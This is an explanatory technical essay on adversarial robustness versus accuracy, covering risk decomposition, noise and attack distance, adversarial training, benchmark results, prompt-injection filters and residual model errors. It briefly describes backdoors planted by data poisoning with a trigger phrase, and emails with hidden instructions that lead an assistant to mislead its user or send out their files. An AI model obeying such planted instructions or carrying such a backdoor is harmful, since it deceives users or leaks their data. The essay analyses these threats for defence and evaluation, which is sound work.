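Engineers can describe ordinary and induced errors with the same mathematics. Let x be a case, such as a loan application, y the right answer and f(x) the model's answer. Let x′ be any version of x that the attacker is permitted to produce, including x itself. Then

ordinary risk = chance that f(x) ≠ y

risk under attack = chance that f(x′) ≠ y for at least one permitted x′

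Ordinary risk is 1 minus the accuracy rate, and risk under attack is 1 minus accuracy under attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the second quantity into two parts:

risk under attack = ordinary risk + chance that f(x) is right but some permitted change makes it wrong

This holds because an attacker may leave a case unchanged, so every case the model already gets wrong also counts as wrong under attack. The attacker can add errors only by flipping cases the model would otherwise get right. Zhang and colleagues call these added errors "boundary error" because they occur in cases close to the boundary between one answer and another.

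In the loan example, the lender makes 1,200 mistakes on 10,000 applications. Suppose attackers can make applications look better, within limits, and could get 400 of the 700 refused defaulters approved. Then

16% = 12% + 4%

Accuracy under attack is 84%, which leaves a risk of 16%, and three-quarters of that comes from ordinary errors. The 16% includes all 400 defaulters whom an attacker could get approved, even if few of them ever try, so it isn't a forecast.

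A backdoor can be described in the same way if the permitted changes include adding the trigger. Suppose someone poisoned the lender's model so that it approved any application containing a certain phrase. The model would still be 88% accurate on ordinary applications, but attackers could use the phrase to get all 700 refused defaulters approved, so the risk under attack would rise to 12% + 7% = 19%.

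The equation follows from the definitions, so it is true of every model and is not evidence that accidents and attacks have similar causes. The two parts can also differ greatly in size. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, each case is a point on a line, and the right answer alternates between yes and no from one short stretch to the next. A model that has learned the pattern perfectly has an ordinary risk of zero, but an attacker who can move any point by the length of one stretch can flip every answer, which makes the risk under attack 100%. A model that always answers yes is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

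The example also assumes that the right answer stays the same when the attacker changes the case. The perfect model gives the right answer for the point's new position, and counts as wrong only because the formula compares that answer with the right answer for the original position. This comparison is fair for a stop sign with a sticker on it, which is still a stop sign, and for an applicant who lies about their income. But an applicant who really pays off a debt before applying has changed the facts, and a model that then approves them has not necessarily been fooled.

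### What random noise reveals about attacks

A model's mistakes on randomly disturbed images are linked to its vulnerability to deliberate changes, which is stronger support for calling evasion an accuracy problem. Ford and colleagues studied Gaussian noise, which adds a separate random amount to every number in an image. Most of these amounts are small, with a typical size of s, the standard deviation.

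A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the individual changes, so typical noise has length

s × √150,528 ≈ 388s

Now suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, like a wall, and that noise makes the model wrong 1% of the time. Only movement straight towards the wall matters. In that one direction, the noise follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation s. Such a quantity exceeds 2.3s only 1% of the time, so the wall must be 2.3s away. In general,

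distance to the nearest error = −s × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where μ is the error rate under noise, and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal quantity falls below with probability μ.

Random noise has a total size of 388s, but it is spread over 150,528 directions, so almost none of it moves the image toward the decision boundary. An attacker can put the whole change into the one direction that leads there, and needs only 2.3s. That changes each number in the image by about 0.006s on average, so the altered picture can look untouched even when the random noise is easy to see.

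| Error rate under noise | Distance to the nearest error | How many times longer typical noise is |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3s | 300 |
| 1% | 2.3s | 170 |
| 0.1% | 3.1s | 130 |
| One in a million | 4.8s | 80 |

Reducing the error rate under noise from 1% to one in a million makes errors 10,000 times rarer but only doubles the distance an attacker has to move the input. Typical noise is much longer than the change an attacker needs because the input contains so many numbers. With three numbers instead of 150,528, typical noise would have length 1.7s, less than the 2.3s an attacker needs.

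Real image classifiers don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still worked for models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of photographs. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which a model was wrong 1% of the time, then ran an automated search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary.

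An ImageNet model mistook a panda for a miniature poodle in 0.1% of versions of a photograph with added noise (s = 0.08). These noisy versions were at a distance of about 31 from the original. The formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of only 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, the search found an error 0.024 away, so measuring the distance to one particular mistake can make a picture seem much safer than it is.

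The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is a theorem that covers boundaries of any shape. If a model gets a share μ of the noisy versions of a picture wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those noisy versions lie within a distance of −s × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where s is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. No boundary keeps errors farther from the typical noisy picture than a flat one does. The theorem doesn't apply to the clean original, so for clean pictures the evidence for the link comes from the experiments.

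It also has exceptions. Training one handwritten-digit model to withstand attacks helped it cope with small deliberate changes but not with noise. Noise is only one kind of natural variation. Training against attacks helped a CIFAR-10 model with noise and blur but made it worse in fog or at low contrast. On the most severe contrast test, its accuracy was 55%, compared with 85% for a model trained normally.

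Some accidental changes do as much damage as an attack. An ImageNet model classified 57% of very noisy pictures correctly, but only 10% of the same pictures after JPEG compression, which made differences that people could hardly see.

For images, then, an evasion attacker usually searches out existing errors, which noise or compression can also expose by accident. This gives OWASP's description of evasion a basis beyond the definition of "accuracy". That basis doesn't extend to a backdoor, because the attacker has created the error and random variation will almost never produce the trigger phrase. A developer who made a model more accurate on noisy text would have no reason to expect the backdoor to disappear.

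### Attacks that produce right answers, or none

A successful attack does not always make a model's output false. Suppose somebody tricks a lender's chatbot into revealing a neighbour's income, and the figure is correct. The answer is factually accurate, and it is wrong only because the chatbot's job includes keeping customers' data private. The fine-tuned model in the poisoning experiments raises the same problem, because its harmful answers after the trigger may also be true.

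OWASP can still call this a loss of correctness, because it defines correctness by the system's business function. Testers can include it in an accuracy rate by marking "refuse" as the right answer to certain questions. But if every broken rule counts as an inaccuracy, calling attacks an accuracy problem doesn't help much in deciding what to do. Improving the chatbot's knowledge of the facts would make this leak worse, since it would more often give the neighbour's correct income. A better remedy is to prevent the chatbot from reading files that the user isn't entitled to see. OWASP recommends enforcing such limits in the surrounding system because instructions to a model are too easy to get around.

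An attack can make a model more accurate. The lender in the example wrongly refuses 900 people who would have repaid. If 500 of them falsified their applications and got loans, while no defaulter did the same, mistakes would fall from 1,200 to 700 and accuracy would rise from 88% to 93%. The lender would still want to stop them, because it can't tell applicants who lie but would repay from fraudsters. So the old OWASP wording, that unwanted behaviour caused by an attack is "by definition" an accuracy problem, is too strong if accuracy means the share of correct outputs. The formula for risk under attack leaves out such cases because it assumes that the attacker always chooses the most damaging change.

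Theft is a clearer exception. A competitor might copy a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. The answers can all be correct, and the copy is worth more if they are. In a membership inference attack, which Lin and colleagues class as a security threat, the attacker tries to find out whether a model was trained on a particular person's data. The attacker submits that person's details and looks for signs that it was, such as unusually high confidence. If the training data came from patients at an HIV clinic, a correct output could reveal the person's diagnosis.

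OWASP classes these attacks as confidentiality problems, so they don't contradict its account of correctness. But they mean an organisation can't judge its security by accuracy alone, even accuracy under attack. Theft can also lead to wrong outputs later, because an attacker can use a stolen copy to search for inputs that cause errors. The attacker then avoids sending suspicious queries to the real model, where query limits might have slowed the search or exposed it.

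Prompt injection can cause a loss of correctness or a loss of confidentiality. An email with hidden instructions might make an assistant give its user false information, or it might make the assistant send the user's files to a stranger. The technique is the same in both cases, so a security team has to look at the effect to know which loss has occurred.

OWASP's decision to count a lost service as lost correctness is more debatable. Suppose vandals take the lender's system offline for 1,000 of its 10,000 applicants, and the other 9,000 are typical. Measured as a share of outputs, accuracy is still 88%. Measured as a share of applicants who should have received an answer, it falls to

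90% × 88% = 79.2%

The second measure reflects the applicants' experience better, but it counts unanswered cases as wrong. It would therefore penalise a medical system for declining to classify a blurred scan and passing it to a doctor, which is often the safest choice. For most purposes it is more informative to report separately the share of cases answered and the share of answers that are right.

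OWASP's choice makes more sense when a lack of output is dangerous. If a car's pedestrian detector produces nothing for a second, the effect on a person in the road is the same as if it had missed them in ten consecutive images. The boundary between a wrong answer and no answer can also be unclear. Souly and colleagues call their gibberish backdoor a "denial-of-service" attack, the usual name for an attack on availability, although the model keeps producing text. Nobody could use that text, so it makes little difference whether we call the service unavailable or completely inaccurate.

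### Average errors and worst cases

The main argument against treating attacks as accuracy problems is that ordinary errors and induced errors call for different work, as the checksum example illustrated. Lin and colleagues would therefore separate the two in research and funding. If a company thought of both as "accuracy", it might give the whole job to data scientists who have never had to think like an attacker.

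Ordinary risk and risk under attack differ most in how they can be measured. To estimate ordinary risk, the lender can check a random sample of cases. If 120 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, the true rate is probably between 10% and 14%. A tester can't find an attacker's best move by random sampling, and has to search the permitted changes to each case instead. A failed search may only mean that the tester didn't look hard enough. The result is a minimum for the risk under attack, because a cleverer attacker may find changes that the tester missed.

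Ford and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Measuring robustness exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method is always efficient. Of the hundreds of papers on defences published between 2014 and 2019, they knew of only one whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed. They still argue that research on attacks and research on natural disturbances address essentially the same problem, and that a model that makes mistakes in noise is not secure.

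OWASP's position is closer to Lin and colleagues' than its vocabulary suggests. It groups attacks with other threats to correctness because they have similar effects, without assuming that the same countermeasures will stop them all. Some protections, like the independent emergency braking described earlier, work whatever caused the error, which is why OWASP recommends human oversight and limits on what a model may do. For example, a bank can require a clerk to approve every payment above £1,000. That rule works the same way whether a language model has misread an invoice or followed an instruction hidden in it.

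Ordinary flaws also give attackers openings, as Lin and colleagues recognise. If the lender's model consistently underestimates the risk of applicants who claim to work in a certain trade, a fraudster who notices this will claim to work in that trade. Engineers who correct the flaw to improve accuracy will also stop the fraud.

Testing with random noise can therefore be a simple way to spot defences that don't work. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective. None of them reduced errors in noise, so a noise test would have given their inventors good reason to doubt them. Passing such a test proves much less than failing it. If a model classified 1,000 noisy versions of a picture without a mistake, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate was below about 0.3%. With a flat boundary, an error could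 still lie 2.7s from the original picture, which is less than a hundredth of the length of the noise. Finding that error would take a deliberate search of the kind an attacker would make.

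## Does making a model harder to attack make it more accurate?

Making a model harder to attack sometimes makes it more accurate, but image classifiers usually become more accurate under attack and less accurate on unaltered inputs. Researchers disagree about whether that loss is unavoidable or a fault of current methods. Language models have the same problem in another form, because a filter that blocks attacks also blocks some harmless messages.

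### Training a model on attacks against itself

A tester has to search for an attacker's best move, and adversarial training makes that search part of the training. The version that most researchers build on comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). In a common set-up, the attacker may change each colour value in a picture by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. For each training picture, the program:

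1. makes a small random change to the picture;
2. works out, for every colour value, whether raising or lowering it would make the model's answer worse, and moves it 2 units in that direction, keeping the total change within 8;
3. repeats the second step, typically ten times in all;
4. adjusts the model so that it is more likely to give the altered picture its original label.

In symbols, training looks for the model f with the smallest

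average over the training examples of the largest L(f(x′), y)

where y is the right label, x′ is any permitted version of the picture x, and L measures how wrong an answer is.

The program has to search again each time it returns to a picture, because the model has changed since and may have a different weak spot. A ten-step search makes each round of training take nine times as much computation as an ordinary round, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

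### One weight, two kinds of accuracy

Zhang and colleagues, who split risk under attack into ordinary risk and boundary error, turned that split into a training method called TRADES. It minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × the largest L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term measures how wrong the model is on the unaltered picture. The second measures how far an attacker can move the model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. A model that gave every picture the same label would have a second term of zero but a large first term. The developer uses the weight 1/λ to set how much ordinary accuracy to give up for stability.

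Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten categories, with different weights.

| Weight (1/λ) | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As a model becomes more robust, each further gain sacrifices much more ordinary accuracy. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 gains about six points of accuracy under attack for every point of ordinary accuracy lost, but going from 4 to 5 gains only a third of a point. On handwritten digits, an easier task, going from 0.1 to 5 lowered ordinary accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised accuracy under attack by more than four points.

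### A problem in which the goals conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no method could avoid the loss of accuracy. The model has to tell apart two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One stable feature matches the correct label with probability p, say 95%, and is its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, each only slightly informative.

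Suppose 900 weak features each average 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them points to the right class 54% of the time, but their average, which has a standard deviation of only 1/30, does so 99.9% of the time. A model trained for ordinary accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features and give little weight to the stable feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can't disguise the stable feature, which is always 1 or −1, but can move the weak features' average from 0.1 to −0.1. The weak features then look exactly as they would in the other class, so a model that relies on them is wrong 99.9% of the time.

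A more cautious model could give the stable feature some weight, but counting cases shows how little this helps if the model must stay very accurate. Take 10,000 cases. In 500 of them the stable feature is wrong, so it disagrees with the weak features. A model with an ordinary error of 1% can make only 100 mistakes, so it can side with the stable feature in at most 100 of these 500 disagreements, or 20%. Under attack, the 9,500 cases in which the stable feature is right become disagreements too, and the model can't distinguish them from the original kind. It still sides with the stable feature in at most 20% of them, which gives 1,900 right answers out of 10,000. In the other 500 cases both kinds of feature now point to the wrong class. In general, if d is the ordinary error,

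accuracy under attack ≤ d × p ÷ (1 − p)

With p = 95%, a model with an ordinary error of 1% can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one with an ordinary error of 4% at most 76%. A model that uses only the stable feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Giving up the last four or five points of ordinary accuracy can therefore raise accuracy under attack from at most 19% to 95%. More training data would not help, because the trade-off is part of the problem itself.

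The mathematics is not in dispute, but it is unclear whether real tasks resemble this one, with much of the useful information spread over details that an attacker can easily change. Lending might be such a task if a model's last few points of accuracy came from hundreds of small facts that applicants report about themselves.

### Are real images like that?

In the constructed problem the two classes overlap, because the weak features of one class sometimes look like those of the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for such overlap in four standard image collections. In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures from different categories differ by at least 0.21 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about seven times the usual limit on how much an attacker may change each value, which is 0.031. In the other three collections,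 apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures, those from different categories also differed by at least three times the attacker's limit.

If pictures from different classes always differ by at least 2r, a model can be perfectly accurate even when an attacker changes each picture by less than r. The model gives each picture the label of the nearest class, and a change that small always leaves the picture closer to its own class than to any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from training methods and is not inherent in image classification. But the proof doesn't provide a usable model, because the model would have to measure the distance to every possible picture in each class, and nobody has such a collection.

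Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that current defences lose accuracy partly because models memorise their training examples. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model classified 99.8% of its training pictures correctly but only 83.5% of new ones. The researchers then added dropout, a standard remedy that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On photographs of house numbers, this raised a TRADES model's ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54% to 62%. An undefended model with dropout reached 96.7%, so the defended model was still less accurate on ordinary pictures.

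Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, also attribute the tradeoff to a shortage of data. They illustrate this with a curve fitted to a few points that lie roughly on a line. Adding points just beside the originals, each with the correct value, forces the curve to be flat in those places. The curve may then move further from the true values elsewhere, so adding correct data can make the overall fit worse. Enough data everywhere would prevent this.

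Their remedy uses pictures without labels, which are cheap to collect. An ordinary model labels them, and a second model then trains adversarially on both the original and the newly labelled pictures. With 500,000 extra pictures, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
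| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with extra pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra pictures improved both figures for the adversarially trained model and reduced its loss in ordinary accuracy from 7.9 points to 3.4. The 3.4-point figure slightly understates the loss, because the extra pictures also help an undefended model. When both models have them, the loss is 4.6 points.

The evidence is mixed on how the amount of training data affects the loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss shrank as they added labelled examples. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when examples were scarce, most clearly for handwritten digits, but reduced it when they were plentiful. Extra data can help, but neither result shows that enough of it would eliminate the loss.

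### The best results on RobustBench

Published robustness figures are often too high because the testers' attacks were too weak. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same set of attacks, AutoAttack. Some of these attacks use full knowledge of the model, and others use only its outputs. In a large study, almost every defence was less robust against AutoAttack than its original publication had reported.

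The leaderboard doesn't show how accurate an undefended model would be. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added that comparison for 186 defended models. The table gives the most robust model for each image collection. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 categories of larger ones. The attacker's limit is 8 out of 255 for the CIFAR collections and 4 out of 255 for ImageNet.

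| Collection | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Best undefended model, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The best undefended models have higher ordinary accuracy partly because they have better designs. When Bunzel compared defended models only with undefended ones of exactly the same design, the defended models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the average loss was 4.0 points for models defended against a weaker kind of attack, which limits the overall length of the change to the image.

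The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and later work has achieved better combinations of ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a model with 95.8% ordinary accuracy and 75.0% under attack on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 82.5% and 44.1%. That ordinary accuracy is over seven points higher than that of the leaderboard's best CIFAR-100 model, while accuracy under attack is less than one point lower. The leading models had therefore lost more ordinary accuracy than necessary.

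### Does scale close the gap?

Larger models and more data can improve accuracy both on ordinary pictures and under attack. Wu and colleagues started with a model that scored 94.4% on ordinary pictures and 71.3% under attack. A larger version trained for five times as long produced the results above. Adding artificial pictures from an image generator had an even larger effect. In a shorter run without them, a model scored 77% on ordinary pictures and 57% under attack. Training on a mixture of 90% artificial and 10% real pictures raised these figures to 94% and 74%. With that much data, increasing the TRADES weight above 3 reduced ordinary accuracy without improving accuracy under attack, so the trade-off that Zhang and colleagues measured no longer held in that range.

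But *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that each doubling of the data helps less than the one before, both for ordinary accuracy and for certified accuracy, the share of cases in which a proof rules out every successful attack within the limits. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on CIFAR-10 and fitted a formula to the results. It predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, however large the model and however good the data. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their best model reached 74% with a little over 10²¹ calculations. An extrapolation this long is uncertain, and a better training method could change it, but it suggests that relying on scale alone is impractical.

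The remaining 10% may come from attacks that change what a picture appears to show. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original label. One was originally a picture of a horse, but people who saw the altered version disagreed with that label. A model that no longer answers "horse" is marked wrong, although the attacker has arguably changed the right answer.

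This result also weakens the argument from separation. Yang and colleagues showed that a permitted change can't bring the colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture close to those of a picture in another category. But such a change can evidently still alter what people see, so the perfect model in their proof would keep labelling a picture "horse" even when it no longer looks like one.

Undefended models have also become somewhat harder to disrupt as they have grown. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced attack success by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more images. However, the tests used methods such as random changes, masks and changes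 of style, and did not use the model's inner workings to search for the most damaging change. The results are therefore better evidence of general robustness than of resistance to a determined attacker.

### Filters for language models

A defence can lower a model's attack success rate while making the model less useful. A language model that refused every request would resist every prompt injection and be useless. To judge a defence, a buyer needs to know the attack success rate, how many tasks the model completes when nobody is attacking it, and how many harmless requests it refuses.

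One common defence is a filter that reads each message first and blocks those that look like attacks. The filter is itself a classifier, with its own wrongful refusals and missed attacks, and the base rate matters as much here as it does in lending or face recognition. Suppose one message in 10,000 is an attack, and the filter catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. In a million messages:

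| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Passed | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The filter is 99% accurate, whereas one that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. If every attack would otherwise succeed, the filter prevents 99 induced errors but creates 9,999 ordinary ones by raising false alarms. It does more good than harm only if an average successful attack is more than 101 times as damaging as an average wrongful refusal. That may well be true for an assistant that can make payments, but probably not for one that only suggests recipes.

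The cost grows when one task involves many messages. Suppose an assistant has to read 50 harmless documents to complete a task, and a single alarm stops it. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

So a filter that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless documents could stop the assistant from completing 40% of such tasks, even if nobody attacked it.

A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms. Suppose the filter flagged only one in 10,000 harmless messages and caught 80% of attacks. In a million messages containing 100 attacks, it would catch 80 attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. But the detection rate depends on which attacks the testers tried, and an attacker who can keep rewording a message has many chances to get it past the filter.

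The operator can also make false alarms less harmful. Instead of refusing a flagged message, the system could answer it but not send emails or make payments until a person approves. A harmless user would then lose a little time instead of the answer. This works less well if the assistant's main job is to send emails, because the restriction then blocks the tasks people bought it for.

### When is a defence worth its cost in accuracy?

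Resistance to attack and accuracy improve together when what a model learns to resist an attack also helps it with ordinary inputs. For example, ordinary photographs are often slightly tilted or off-centre. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained a model to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts, its accuracy under that attack rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and its ordinary accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. Adding unlabelled pictures to the training raised the figures to 75.1% and 95.8%.

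The two goals conflict when a model's accuracy depends partly on details that are informative in ordinary cases but easy for an attacker to change. Making the model ignore those details protects it but also discards information. For photographs, better data and training have reduced the resulting loss of accuracy, and much of the remaining loss may be avoidable. The same is less likely in lending, because the classes overlap. Of 100 applicants with the same estimated risk, some will repay and others will default, so the argument that relies on separate classes doesn't apply. A lender might do better to keep using the details and make them harder to fake, for example by checking incomes with employers.

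Where a conflict remains, the right choice depends partly on how common attacks are. If a share q of all inputs come from attackers, then

overall accuracy = (1 − q) × ordinary accuracy + q × accuracy under attack

The best undefended model for CIFAR-10 has an ordinary accuracy of 99.5%, and its accuracy under attack is probably close to zero, like that of the undefended models above. The most robust model on the leaderboard has an ordinary accuracy of 93.6% and an accuracy under attack of 75.3%. It makes fewer mistakes than the undefended model only if more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. Researchers sometimes rank defences by the average of the two figures, as *Robust Alignment* (2026) does when comparing its method with nine others. That average equals overall accuracy only when half of all inputs are attacks.

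Attacks are usually much rarer than that. Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will hardly ever see an altered street sign. If one sign in 1,000 were altered, the defended model in this example would be the better choice only if an error caused by an attack did about 78 times as much harm as an ordinary one. A misread stop sign does the same harm whatever the cause, so the defended model could injure more people.

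Two things can change that conclusion. Attackers choose their targets, so an error they cause in a payment system is likely to involve a large payment. They also return to systems they have beaten, so a low rate of attacks on a well-defended system is weak evidence of what would happen without the defence. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the Act doesn't specify what role accuracy should play in measuring robustness and security.

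A small average loss of accuracy can also be a large loss for one group. Yang and colleagues warn that a model could do badly on a rare class without much effect on its overall accuracy. A developer who accepts a loss of two percentage points should therefore check which cases it affects. If the loss is entirely in a group that makes up 4% of cases, the model's accuracy on that group has fallen by 50 percentage points.

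## Which errors remain when every attack is blocked?

In the loan example, attackers could raise the lender's mistakes from 1,200 to 1,600 by getting 400 more defaulters approved. Blocking every attack would prevent those 400 mistakes, but the other 1,200 would remain.

| | Attackers succeed | Security blocks every attack |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to people who default | 700 | 300 |
| Refusals of people who would repay | 900 | 900 |
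| All mistakes | 1,600 | 1,200 |

Blocking every attack prevents a quarter of the 1,600 mistakes but none of the 900 wrongful refusals, because no attacker caused those. If, as before, the lender loses $9,000 on each default and misses out on $1,000 of profit each time it refuses a good borrower, the 1,600 mistakes cost it $7.2 million. Blocking the attacks saves half of that, $3.6 million, so the lender may be very pleased even though the 900 good borrowers are still refused.

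The remaining 1,200 mistakes can have several causes, and security work helps with few of them.

### Outcomes that the data cannot predict

Some defaults result from later events, such as an illness, that nothing in the application could have revealed. In the earlier example of 100 applicants who each have a 12% risk of default, approving all of them produces 12 mistakes on average. No other rule would make fewer, because the lender has no way to tell these people apart. For applicants in general,

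lowest possible error rate = average of min(p, 1 − p)

where p is an applicant's risk of default given the available information, and min(p, 1 − p) is the smaller of the two numbers. A lender that sets its threshold to maximise profit will make more mistakes than this minimum.

Engineers can lower the minimum error rate only by finding information that separates future defaulters from other applicants, such as bank transactions that show how steady someone's income is. Security doesn't help with this because it protects existing information without adding more. The extra data also gives thieves more to steal, so collecting it creates more security work. The lender can also make its unavoidable mistakes less harmful, for example by offering a small first loan instead of a refusal.

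### Distribution shift

A traffic camera in the UK misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a licence plate, and officials fined an unrelated person. The article *When it comes to AI incidents*, on the OECD's website, gives this as an example of an accidental incident. The plate-reading software was probably trained mostly on pictures of vehicles, with few examples of lettering on clothes.

If someone had printed another driver's plate number on a shirt to get that driver fined, the same output would have been an induced error. Catching that person would not prevent errors caused by shirts that people wear innocently. Teaching the software to tell a shirt from a car would prevent both errors, but this is engineering work that improves security as a side effect.

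A model can also become inaccurate when conditions change after training. Suppose a model estimates that 1,000 loan applicants each have a 5% risk of default. That was right when engineers built the model, but rising unemployment has since increased the risk to 12%. The lender expects to earn $500,000 from these loans and instead loses $200,000, although nobody has tampered with the model or its data.

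The usual remedy is to watch for changes and retrain the model on newer cases. A lender that waits for defaults will notice the change late, because a borrower may keep paying for a year before stopping. Comparing new applications with old ones gives an earlier warning, but only if the applications look different. In this example they might not, since people could report the same jobs and incomes as before but be more likely to lose them. A security team that watches for sudden changes in a model's results as a sign of tampering may also notice such a shift.

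### Wrong records and software faults

A model learns from the outcomes in its training records, whether or not they are true. Suppose a clerical fault marks 5% of repaid loans as defaults. People whose true risk is p then appear to default at a rate of

p + 5% × (1 − p)

A group with a true risk of 6% appears to have a risk of 10.7%. The lender refuses anyone above 10%, so it refuses the whole group. In effect, the fault has lowered the lender's threshold from 10% to about 5.3% without anyone choosing this.

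Testing the model on other records from the same source would not reveal the problem, because those records also contain false defaults. The lender would have to check a sample against independent evidence, such as the payments it received. The wrong entries in credit files described earlier do similar damage later, when the model assesses an applicant.

If a fraudster had falsified the records, this would be poisoning, and limits on who can edit them might have prevented it. Those limits don't stop an authorised clerk from making a mistake, and they then block unauthorised changes to the wrong entry just as they do for correct ones.

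Faults in the software around a model have the same effect. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the errors in the Arkansas home-care software gave wrong results for more than 19% of the people in the programme. The errors came to light only in court, though tests comparing the program with the written formula could have found them sooner. According to OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls*, AI engineers often neglect automated software tests because they mistake a model's good performance for proof of correctness.

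### A target that leaves out something important

Starbucks introduced an algorithm that scheduled shifts according to how busy it predicted each shop would be. Workers' schedules kept changing, often at short notice, and their hours varied dramatically from week to week. Hoffmann calls this "integration harm", which is harm caused by where and how an organisation uses a system that works as intended.

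The scheduling system kept costs down but took no account of the staff's need for predictable hours and pay. It could still have received an excellent score for how accurately it predicted customer numbers. More accurate predictions would not have solved the problem, and they might even have made schedules less stable by making them follow demand more closely.

Lenders can make the same kind of mistake. A model that predicts who will fall 90 days behind treats a borrower who pays late but in full the same as one who never pays. A lender that wants to know how much money it will lose should train the model to predict that amount.

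The remedy is to choose a better target, preferably after asking the people the system will affect. Starbucks could have limited how late a shift could change, even if this raised its costs. Preventing attacks would not have helped, because the algorithm was already optimizing for the target the company had set.

### Invented statements by language models

Language models sometimes produce false statements that sound fluent and confident, such as a wrong birthday or a citation to a court case that never existed. Researchers call these errors "hallucinations". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the first stage of training makes some of these errors likely even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that common ways of scoring models then reward guessing.

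In the first stage, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training text. Kalai and colleagues connect this with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A test of this could mix valid statements with an equal number drawn at random from all the possible wrong ones. A language model can take the test if we treat a high enough probability for a statement as an answer of "valid".

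Suppose there are 1,000 possible wrong statements, and the cut-off is a probability of one in 1,000. If 200 of the wrong statements pass, each has a probability above one in 1,000, so together they have a probability above 20%. The model must therefore produce a wrong statement more than 20% of the time. On the test itself, those 200 cause an error rate of only 10%, because wrong statements make up just half of the questions. In general,

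share of generated statements that are wrong ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − a correction

The correction is small if invalid statements far outnumber valid ones and the model's probabilities fit its training text well. The formula means that a model at this stage will often get a subject wrong if valid and invalid statements about it are hard to tell apart.

Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern, so knowing one person's birthday doesn't help a model work out another's. Kalai and colleagues use the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data to estimate how many a model won't know. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear just once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

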